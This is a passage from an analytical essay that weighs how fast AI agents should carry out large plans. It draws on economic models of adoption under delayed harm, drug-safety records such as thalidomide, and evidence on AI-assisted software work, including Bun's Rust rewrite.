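The table also contains the result that Acemoglu and Lensman call surprising. The technology that improves faster starts to spread a little earlier but takes longer to reach every sector.

Faster growth in a technology can justify slower adoption for two reasons. The first is that damage is assumed to grow with the technology's quality, since a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands. A sector that cannot stop using the technology then suffers growing damage. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at one unit a year is worth about 71 units today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 units if it grows by 3.8%. The second reason is that fast growth reduces the loss from delay. When output grows at almost the discount rate, the distant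 future counts nearly as much as the present, so missing the first few years loses only a small part of the total benefit. Under these assumptions, the best level of adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate.

When damages are small, the conclusion reverses, and faster growth means the planner should adopt the new technology sooner. If a sector's output from the technology exceeds the damage, using it there will eventually be worthwhile even after a disaster, and faster growth brings that day closer. Adoption should still be gradual, so that the planner avoids being stuck for years with a technology that isn't yet good enough to outweigh its harm.

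The reversal also happens when damage doesn't grow as the technology improves, a case covered in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix*. Faster growth then always calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker than in the main case.

Even with large, growing damages, the ranking in the table depends on the discount rate. At 6% instead of 4%, the same condition gives full adoption after about 31 years for the slower-growing technology and 24 for the faster-growing one. The claim that better technology calls for more patience is therefore much weaker than the claim that adoption should be gradual.

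The paradox has little force for plans like the irrigation scheme, because salt does the same damage to a field whether a clerk or an AI agent scheduled the canal. The case with fixed damages fits these plans better, but the comparison between a year's lost benefit and the expected loss from getting stuck still applies.

Private firms would adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a sector does damage to society worth four times its output but bears only half of that damage. If firms decided, full adoption would come after about 31 and 40 years at the two growth rates, instead of 43 and 59. Firms can also adopt in the wrong order if the sectors most dangerous to society are the most profitable to convert. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can then improve the outcome by keeping the new technology out of the most harmful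 sectors until a set date.

The case for each of these waits assumes that people learn nothing extra from using the technology more widely. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early adoption might help people learn, and the economist Joshua Gans based a reply on that possibility. The next section discusses his reply.

### Harm that may already be under way

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner who has not switched any sector faces no risk of the disaster. A ministry with 300 villages on a suspect canal design is in a different position, since it may already have done the damage. Liski and Salanié (2026) model this situation in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. People raise the level of something, such as the temperature or the number of infections, and trigger a catastrophe when it crosses an unknown threshold. Nobody sees the trigger, and the catastrophe occurs only after a random delay.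 Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, where the skater may still have time to turn back after the first crack appears and before the ice gives way.

They define the legacy of the past as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. Once people stop taking new steps, the legacy falls over time. If it starts at π₀ and the average delay is 1/λ years, then after t quiet years it is

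$$\pi(t) = \frac{\pi_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\pi_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \pi_0}$$

Suppose the ministry halts with a 30% chance that it has already triggered a catastrophe, and that the average delay between trigger and catastrophe is ten years. Out of 1,000 ministries in this position, 300 would have triggered one, and about 29 of those would see it occur in the first year. Of the 971 ministries that had a quiet year, 271 would still have a catastrophe coming. One quiet year therefore lowers the probability from 30% to about 28%. After ten quiet years it is about 14%, and it takes 21 years to reach 5%.

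The faster a plan is carried out, the less we can learn from seeing no harm by the time it ends. Suppose a plan carries a 30% risk of harm, spread evenly over its steps. If the plan takes ten years and no harm has appeared by the end, the legacy (the chance that it has done harm that hasn't shown yet) is 21%, because the effects of the early steps have had years to appear. If the plan takes one year, the legacy at the end is 29%. A minister who points to a finished scheme without any complaints has much weaker evidence in the second case. But the evidence improves if the ministry waits. After nine more years with no visible harm, the legacy of the one-year plan is down to 14%, lower than that of the ten-year plan when it finishes.

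These figures assume that the harm can appear at any time, but many physical harms take some minimum time to appear. If salt never hurts a harvest before the fourth year, the ministry learns nothing from seeing no damage in the first three years, and learns almost everything in the fourth. For such harms, a pause that is slightly too short is nearly worthless.

Liski and Salanié find that whether a large legacy calls for more caution depends on whether pulling back would reduce the damage. If the eventual loss is much the same whatever people do now, a planner who thinks the catastrophe is probably on its way should enjoy the benefits while they last, a response they call fatalism. If the loss depends strongly on the level of activity when the catastrophe strikes, the planner should pull back, wait, and then return to the old level if nothing happens. In this second case, a larger legacy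 means pulling back further or for longer.

In the carbon-budget example, each extra unit of emissions brings a benefit now and makes the eventual catastrophe worse by a fixed amount. Someone who knew that the catastrophe was coming would multiply the extra damage by λ/(λ + ρ) to discount it for the delay. This factor is 0.71 for an average delay of ten years (λ = 0.1) and a discount rate of 4% (ρ = 0.04). If the benefit is more than 71% of the extra damage, a larger legacy justifies a larger total budget, and beyond a certain legacy there is no limit at all. If the benefit is less than that and the legacy is large enough, the best policy is to cut the stock first.

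Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why similar countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist regarded the virus as essentially uncontainable and kept restrictions fairly light, while Finland and Norway suppressed it early, hoping to prevent a disaster. The example fits their theory loosely, because they attribute a low legacy to Finland and Norway, but in their model infections fall at first only when pulling back helps and the legacy is high. They also offer no direct evidence of what the governments believed.

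Pulling back would help with the irrigation scheme, because every further season of watering adds salt. Closing the gates while waiting for the soil tests would limit the loss in villages that already have canals. If a ministry had instead released a fast-breeding fish into its reservoirs, stopping further releases would help much less, because the fish already there would keep spreading.

### Evidence from new medicines

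Countries approve the same drug at different times, so medicine offers a rough comparison between early and late adopters. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957 and that pregnant women also took for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, a review of its history.

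That month, the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a wave of babies born without arms. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article on the American doctor who investigated the disaster, explains that the drug stops the limbs from forming if the mother takes it between the 35th and 49th day of pregnancy. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children harmed at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* gives only 3,000 worldwide, perhaps because it counts limb defects that doctors reported at the time.

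The United States escaped most of this because its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug. *Thalidomide-Revisited* attributes this to reports of nerve damage in adults. A British doctor, Leslie Florence, had described numbness and cramps in patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. So the FDA held the drug back because of one harm, and during the delay a much worse one came to light abroad. Neither economic model includes this benefit of waiting, since each has only one kind of disaster.

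But the United States learned of the birth defects from children in other countries. If every government had waited, nobody would have found the defects in 1961. About four years passed between the first sales and Lenz's discovery, although each injury was visible at birth, within about eight months of the dose. Most of the harm lag was the time it took to detect the pattern, and doctors could have shortened it by comparing records sooner, without any delay in approval.

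Thalidomide is an extreme case. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers ordinary drugs. It followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and public safety communications from the FDA. It found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the medicines (32%). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for the middle half of the affected medicines it was between 2.5 and 6 years. Only three of the events were withdrawals, so most of the problems changed how doctors used a medicine without taking it off the market.

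Downing and colleagues also checked whether hurried approvals led to more trouble. Their answer was mixed:

| Type of approval | Rate of later safety events, relative to other medicines |
|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times |
| Approval close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 times |
| Review shorter than 200 days | 0.46 times |

Accelerated approval lets a medicine onto the market on early signs of benefit, and an approaching deadline may push reviewers to settle open questions too soon. A very short review may just mean that the evidence was clear. If so, the danger comes more from deciding before the evidence is good enough than from deciding in few days. The study found associations and can't show that haste caused the events. Medicines that get accelerated approval often treat serious diseases, and may be riskier for that reason.

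*Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the lag has shortened. It examined 560 medicines approved from 2001 to 2019, and the FDA took safety action on 23% of them. A 2007 law gave the agency stronger powers to monitor medicines after approval. Among medicines with a safety action in their first five years, the median wait for it was 3.1 years before the law took effect and 1.8 years afterwards. Across all medicines, however, the study found no statistically significant difference in the time to a first action, so the law may not be the reason for the shorter wait.

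The record on new medicines supports a pause less directly than it seems to. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reports that most trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Longer trials would catch harms that develop slowly, but rare harms show up only when many more people take the medicine. If the FDA had kept all 222 medicines off the market for another four years without enlarging the trials, it would have missed many of the problems that emerged later, and patients would have gone without the 151 medicines that had no safety event for those years.

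### What the wait costs

The main objection to holding back is that people go without the benefits in the meantime. The comparison with the ministry's old ten-year rollout doesn't answer this objection. A farmer who waits five years for water that the agents could have brought in one still loses four years of harvests.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on the odds. The four-year pause makes each of the 950 later villages wait four years longer. Let p be the chance that the design is flawed, b the value of a year's water to a village, and H the loss to a village from salted fields. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the first fifty villages are certain to reveal any flaw, and that a flawed scheme brings no benefit before the salt sets in. The pause is then worthwhile if

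$$pH > (1-p)Lb$$

where L is the harm lag, here four years. If the chance of a flaw is 20%, ruining a village's fields must cost more than 16 years of water for the pause to pay. At 50% the figure is four years, and at 5% it is 76.

A ministry that can wash the salt out within a few years should therefore go ahead at a 20% risk, and one that would lose the land for a generation should wait. If the harm took thirty years to appear, waiting would be justified at that risk only if the loss exceeded 120 years of water. Few harms are that bad, so when harm is very slow to appear, the ministry should usually look for an early sign in the soil rather than hold back the whole scheme to see whether harvests fail.

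## The case that faster use brings harm to light sooner

Soil tests can give early warning of salt, but for some harms nobody knows what to test for. People discover such harms only by using the technology, so a principal who holds back its use also delays their discovery. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) made this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In their model, the planner learns equally fast whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has, an assumption Gans calls "lab learning".

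*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a paper summary from Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. If regulators can't learn about these harms during a pause, the pause only delays the benefits. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, takes a similar view. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) quote him as saying that the risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

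### Gans's two-period model

In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. The adoption levels, x₁ and x₂, run from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and full adoption then also does damage d per period, where d is larger than b. The planner discounts the second period by a factor δ below one.

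If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x₁. Adoption at a quarter of the full level therefore gives a 25% chance of finding the harm, and full adoption makes it certain. If no harm appears, Bayes' rule lowers the planner's belief to

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu(1-x_1)}{\mu(1-x_1)+1-\mu}$$

Suppose first that the planner can reverse the adoption. Without any learning, adoption pays only if μ is below b/d, which is 25% when b = 1 and d = 4. With learning, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of b − μd and also reveals the truth. The planner then drops a harmful technology and keeps a safe one, so the second period is worth δ(1 − μ)b. The sum is positive if

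$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

With δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable prior rises from 25% to about 39%. This uses d + δb in the denominator, which follows from the derivation in the January 2024 manuscript. The formula printed above that derivation has d − δb instead, which would give 61%.

The reason for going fast shows up clearly at a prior of 30%, where a planner who couldn't learn would refuse the technology:

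| First-period adoption | Expected value of first period | Belief if no harm appears | Expected value of both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.02 | 28% | −0.02 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 18% | 0.13 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0% | 0.43 |

A 10% trial is worse than no adoption. If no harm appears in the first period, the planner's belief that the technology is harmful falls only to 28%, which is still too high to justify adoption. The planner therefore bears the risk of the trial and then abandons the technology. When adoption is reversible, the best choice in this model is always full adoption or none.

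That result depends on assuming that the chance of finding the harm equals the level of adoption. If so, using a flawed canal design in fifty of the ministry's 1,000 villages would have only a 5% chance of revealing the flaw. But if the engineers have underestimated the salt, the problem should appear in many of those fifty villages.

Guerreiro and colleagues use a more flexible formula, in which a release to n users yields information with probability (n/κ)^α. κ is the smallest number of users that makes information certain, and α is a number below one that sets how likely smaller releases are to yield it. Gans's assumption is the limiting case in which κ is the whole population and α reaches one. For salt, κ might be a few dozen well-chosen villages, and the planner could then learn nearly as much from a trial as from the whole scheme. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's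 restricted release of the AI model Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, as a case of a firm limiting use to learn about risks first.

### Adoption that cannot be undone

Gans also considers the case where adoption is irreversible, so x₂ can't be lower than x₁. He asks whether the prospect of learning makes the planner adopt more or less in the first period than a planner who never learns. An optimistic planner has a prior below b/d and would adopt without learning.

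| How the planner learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt sooner | Optimist: adopt later. Pessimist: adopt sooner |
| In the lab | No change | Optimist: adopt later. Pessimist: no change |

When adoption is reversible, lab learning doesn't change the planner's first-period choice, because the evidence arrives whatever the planner does and any mistake lasts at most one period. When adoption is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait for the lab evidence, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's result.

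When adoption is irreversible, the units that reveal the harm go on suffering it, so the chance to learn from use can either lower or raise the best initial level of adoption. With the same values of b, d and δ as before, a planner with a prior of 20% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but the chance to learn lowers the best first step to 69% of full adoption. A planner with a prior of 28% would refuse to adopt if there were nothing to learn, but given the chance to learn should start at 42% and expand if no harm appears.

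However, much less risk is acceptable when a plan is irreversible. Under Gans's formula, a pessimist should make a partial start at priors up to 33%, but the formula omits a comparison with never adopting at all. When that comparison is included, a partial start is worthwhile only up to a prior of about 29%. Learning by use can therefore raise the acceptable prior for an irreversible plan from 25% to at most 29%, compared with 39% for a reversible one.

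Gans's policy advice is more cautious than "ship and learn". *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a commentary for general readers, recommends running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and changing institutions and infrastructure to make adoption easier to reverse. In his paper, Gans also wants governments to support alternative designs, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant one proves harmful. The steppe farms had no such alternative when the wind began to blow their soil away.

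### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning by use. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means being able to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy because nobody can foresee most of what will go wrong.

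Wildavsky concluded that "there can be no safety without risk". According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he argued that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufacturing came from trial and error. A rule that requires everyone to follow the safest current practice stops them from finding a safer one. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may also lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

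Wildavsky had already defended this position in the spring of 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to American Scientist, he argued that such accidents show that risk is part of life. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay against precautionary regulation, applies the same reasoning to AI. It cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for cutting off learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

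Wildavsky and Gans recommend different things, though. Wildavsky defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or soften big ones. That approach works best with many small, varied trials. In the reversible case, Gans's model favours a single trial that is as large as possible. A scheme in which AI agents connect 1,000 villages to one canal design in two years may suit Gans's model, but it is a poor example of the trial and error Wildavsky defended.

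Some trials are also too big or too slow to learn from in time. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of US regulation of risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) agree that complex decisions require trial and error. But they think it works badly when a trial covers a very large area, the damage is permanent or the evidence comes late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People used all three widely, so a shortage of users can't explain the delay.

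Morone and Woodhouse also point out that Americans were using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals, too many for anyone to watch each one closely. AI agents that carried out many plans at once could create the same problem. Each plan would produce its own evidence, but there would be fewer people per plan to notice it.

### Harm that comes after the next decision

In Gans's model, the planner always learns the result of full adoption before the second decision. The following extension, which is not from a published source, lets the harm take longer to show. Let q be the chance that a harmful technology, once fully adopted, shows its harm before the planner decides again. The planner stops if harm shows and continues otherwise. The damage still counts in the period of use that causes it.

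In the second period, a harmful technology costs the planner only the lost benefit b if the harm has shown, but does the full damage d alongside that benefit if it hasn't. Full adoption then has a positive expected value if

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta\left(qb+(1-q)d\right)}$$

The threshold is 39% at q = 1, which matches Gans's, and falls to 30% at q = 0.5 and 27% at q = 0.2. At q = 0 it is b/d, or 25%, the same as for a planner who can't learn anything. The argument for rapid adoption therefore weakens as the harm lag grows beyond the time between decisions, and it disappears when no harm can show in time.

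A fast executor can lower q by bringing the next decision forward. Suppose the harm lag is exponentially distributed with an average of four years. If the ministry decides on a second province five years after finishing the first, q is 71%. If its agents are ready to start after one year and the ministry lets them, q is 22%. With a fixed lag of four years, q would drop from 100% to zero, and the ministry would have put a whole province at risk without getting any of the evidence meant to justify the risk.

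Climate policy raises the same problem. Gerlagh and Liski (2016), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, study how to price emissions when the long-run damage is unknown. They find that while past warming is too small for anyone to learn about that damage, the best carbon price grows faster than the economy. Once warming has gone far enough that a disaster could have happened but hasn't, the price grows more slowly than the economy.

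### When wider use brings an earlier warning

Whether more users shorten the wait for a first warning depends on why the harm is late. The table, which is also not from a published source, gives the average wait for the first harm under three assumptions about the lag. In each case, every unit of a flawed plan starts on the same day and would eventually suffer the harm.

| Units in use | Independent lags, ten years on average | The same, after a four-year minimum | Shared drought, one year in five |
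|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 years | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.01 years | 4.01 years | 5 years |

In the first column, each unit's lag is exponentially distributed and independent of the others, as is roughly true of pump failures. With n units, the average wait for the first failure is the average lag divided by n, so 100 pumps with an average lag of ten years should give a first warning after about five weeks on average.

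One failure may look like bad luck, and officials may want to see ten before they suspect the design. With 100 pumps, the tenth failure comes after about a year on average. With only ten, it takes 29 years, because every one has to fail. So for harms of this kind, Gans is right that wide use brings earlier and clearer evidence.

Most of the gain comes from the first 100 units, though. Going from one unit to 100 cuts the average wait for a first harm from ten years to five weeks. Going from 100 to 1,000 shortens it by only about another month and puts 900 more units at risk.

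Real executors also take time to connect units. If an executor connects v units a year and the average lag is m years, the average time from the start to the first harm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi m}{2v}}$$

At 100 villages a year, with m at ten years, the first harm comes after about five months, when the executor has connected 40 villages. At 500 villages a year, it comes after about two months, but the executor has connected 89 villages by then. Working five times faster shortens the wait for the first harm by a factor of about 2.2 and increases the number of villages already connected by the same factor.

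Which of these matters more depends on whether connecting a village can be undone. At either speed, the villages together use the canals for an average of ten village-years before the first harm appears. If the danger ends when the ministry closes the gates, the faster rollout reveals the harm sooner with no extra exposure. If a connection is permanent, the faster rollout has connected twice as many villages by then. A slow response would also cancel the advantage. If the ministry takes a year to halt the work, that year adds about 90 village-years of canal use at the old speed and 340 at the new one.

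The second column adds four years in which no unit can show harm, as when salt hasn't yet reached the roots. A larger trial then shortens only the random part of the wait, so even a trial of a million villages wouldn't reveal harm from the salt until those four years had passed.

In the third column, the damage shows only when a drought comes, and the same drought reaches every village. If droughts come in one year out of five, the average wait is five years, whether the trial covers one village or 1,000. More villages can shorten the wait if their weather differs. With trials in five rainfall zones whose droughts are independent, the first drought comes after about a year and a half on average. The Soviet drought of 1955 hit the steppe but not the old grain regions in the west, so a plow design tried in both would have met dry conditions that year. When a harm has a shared trigger, a ministry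 learns faster by spreading its trial villages across zones than by adding more villages in the same zone.

### Harms that a small trial misses

The argument for wide use is stronger when harms are rare. If a medicine seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 10% chance of including even one injury. The trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance, and on average three of them would be injured. But 30,000 patients may be a tiny fraction of a drug's market, so the need for a large trial doesn't by itself justify releasing the drug to everyone.

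Having many users also does not guarantee that harm will be discovered quickly. Thalidomide's harm took about four years to discover, even though the drug was sold around the world. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the burdens of new technology as typically diffuse as well as delayed, and diffuse harm can go unrecognised even when the total is large.

The seller may also have reasons to keep quiet. Frances Xu Lee studies harms that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered them. A seller that must compensate consumers for such harms has an incentive to test its product secretly, so that it can fix or withdraw a bad one before the public notices. It also has an incentive to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak the results. Learning by use therefore depends on someone collecting and publishing reports of harm.

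Other harms appear only at scale, and no small trial can find them, however long it runs. Fifty villages may draw water from a river without trouble even if 1,000 would run it dry. Gans makes this point about a new social media algorithm, which may seem innocuous in the short term but change how people behave once it is widely used.

He adds that small tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. AI that writes essays makes students' work harder to assess and may demotivate students. A short test would detect these effects but miss the new ways of learning that develop over a longer time, so regulators might hold back something harmless.

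When a harm appears only at scale, working faster reveals it sooner but may also carry the work further past the safe limit. Suppose the river can supply 600 villages and a shortage takes a year to show downstream. At 100 villages a year, the executor passes the limit after six years, and the ministry notices a year later, with 700 villages connected. At 500 a year, it passes the limit after about 14 months and has connected all 1,000 villages by the time the shortage shows. The ministry finds out nearly five years sooner, but with 400 villages too many instead of 100. The earlier discovery is worth the larger excess if closing canal gates is easy, but not if farmers have already moved to the new land.

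One country can also learn from another's adoption, as the United States did with thalidomide. Gans notes that this gives each country a reason to wait, which leaves all of them with too little evidence.

### Fast warnings and slow ones

Gans's argument is the stronger one when harms strike different users at different times, appear soon enough to affect the next decision, and can be ended by halting use. It is also stronger for harms that are rare or appear only at scale, provided the planner can reverse course, because a small trial may never find them. Many faults in software that its maker can withdraw are probably of this kind.

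The case for holding back is stronger when the harm has a long minimum latency or the damage is permanent. It is also stronger when the harm depends on a shared trigger that comes only every few years, unless trials can run in several climates. Pausing the irrigation scheme after 100 villages loses little, because the table shows the first warning of salt coming only about a month later than with 1,000.

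Most large plans can go wrong in more than one of these ways. If agents connect all 1,000 villages and nobody reports a problem in the following year, the ministry has good evidence that the pumps are sound but none yet about the salt. It may still take the lack of reports as a reason to start on the next province.

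## The case that AI will not shorten rollout much outside software

The examples so far assume that AI agents can connect 1,000 villages in one or two years instead of ten, which may be wrong. An irrigation scheme needs land, pipes, excavators, permits, electricity for the pumps and farmers who will accept a canal across their fields. An agent may draft a contract in a second, but concrete still takes just as long to set. If physical work and getting what the scheme needs take up most of a plan's time, AI will barely shorten the rollout, and a flaw will come to light at about the same point in the work as before.

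### Speed limits outside the machine

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known version of this case. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that inventing a new AI method, building products from it and getting people to use them are separate stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. So they think the economic effects would be slow no matter how fast the methods improved.

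Electricity is the main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, its gains hardly showed in productivity figures. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the building alone. The gains came once they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

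Safety also slows rollout. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers couldn't risk putting many more cars on the road after each improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release, while a diagnostic system that matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics.

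Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this argument even for systems far more capable than today's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists what would still limit it, beginning with the "speed of the outside world". Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. He also lists missing data, chaotic systems, physical laws, and human laws and habits.

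But Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He also thinks some delays that look physical come from a shortage of ideas. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

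Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful. In a 2025 guide to their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that an AI system can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own technical design. Narayanan later qualified this in a talk the newsletter published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), saying the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself recursively. He still expected the slowest stage, in which organisations rearrange themselves around the technology, to take decades, and said it had not really started even in software.

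*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing position, that a sufficiently capable system might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems. Electricity would then be a poor guide to how long AI's rollout would take. The evidence on adoption is inconclusive. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier, and the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI had in two. Narayanan and Kapoor object to counting users. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The length of a rollout depends more on hours of use than on the number of users, and also on which tasks those hours are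 spent on.

### How one slow stage bounds the whole

Suppose the stages of a plan follow one another, and agents can speed up some of them. Let f be the share of the plan's time that those stages take, and s the factor by which the agents speed them up. The whole plan then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If the agents finish their stages instantly, f/s falls to zero and the formula becomes 1/(1 − f). The table applies it to a ten-year plan.

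| Share of the time that agents can speed up | Whole plan, if those stages go ten times faster | Whole plan, if they take no time | Time left of ten years, if they take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times faster | 1.25 times faster | 8 years |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster | 5 years |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster | 2 years |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster | 1 year |
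| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster | 5 weeks |

Agents would have to cut 80% of the irrigation scheme's schedule to finish it in two years instead of ten. Paperwork probably doesn't take up that much of the schedule. If it takes up 20%, even instant paperwork leaves eight years of digging and laying pipe, and the committed share rises only from 50% to 63%.

Even that gain assumes the crew waits for each village's papers before it digs. A sensible office would prepare the next village's papers while the crew is digging in this one, so the crew would never wait and instant paperwork wouldn't shorten the rollout.

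Rollout time also excludes the surveys and designs done before the first connection. Finishing them faster would make the evidence appear earlier, without increasing the number of villages connected by then. Building the dam at Sanmenxia faster would likewise have brought the evidence forward.

### What happened in software

Agents should be fastest at software, since the work never leaves the computer. The most striking case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post, quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year for a rewrite, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If his estimate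 is right, the job went about 33 times faster.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel to rewrite all 535,496 lines in about two days. Two adversarial reviews checked each batch of changes before an agent saved it. After the rewrite, none of the code compiled, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. The agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. So the rewriting took only about a fifth of the 11 days.

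The job suited agents unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked whatever language the program was in. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Sumner as saying he still spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work and reading the output for problems. Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, but Willison found that on 19 July the newest regular release of Bun was still the one from 12 May.

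Anthropic writes that such translations used to take years and that its developers had completed ten in a month. Anthropic sells the models, so its account is partly advertising, but Bun's port has at least been running on users' computers. Other companies' demonstrations are harder to check. Google claimed in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code.

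Everyday programming has sped up much less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had told them to double their output. The study measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for checking before they are added to the shared code. A developer's output doubled only after about nine months of using the AI tool. Across all developers, pull requests were 1.8 times as frequent by April 2026. Their median length also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so each one contained more to check.

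Bug fixes grew more than anything else, to 2.6 times their earlier rate. The study could not show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code, though fixes followed AI-written changes no more often than new features did. Some of the extra output came from developers working more. They were active one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%.

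A finished pull request may never reach a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to follow the gains from the first line of code to the published release. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

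| Measure | Level with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification made here, that estimate gives an output of

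$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where X is the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage. Both start at 1, and so does Y. If X doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%. Nearly all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling, and after that only more reviewing, or less need for it, would help.

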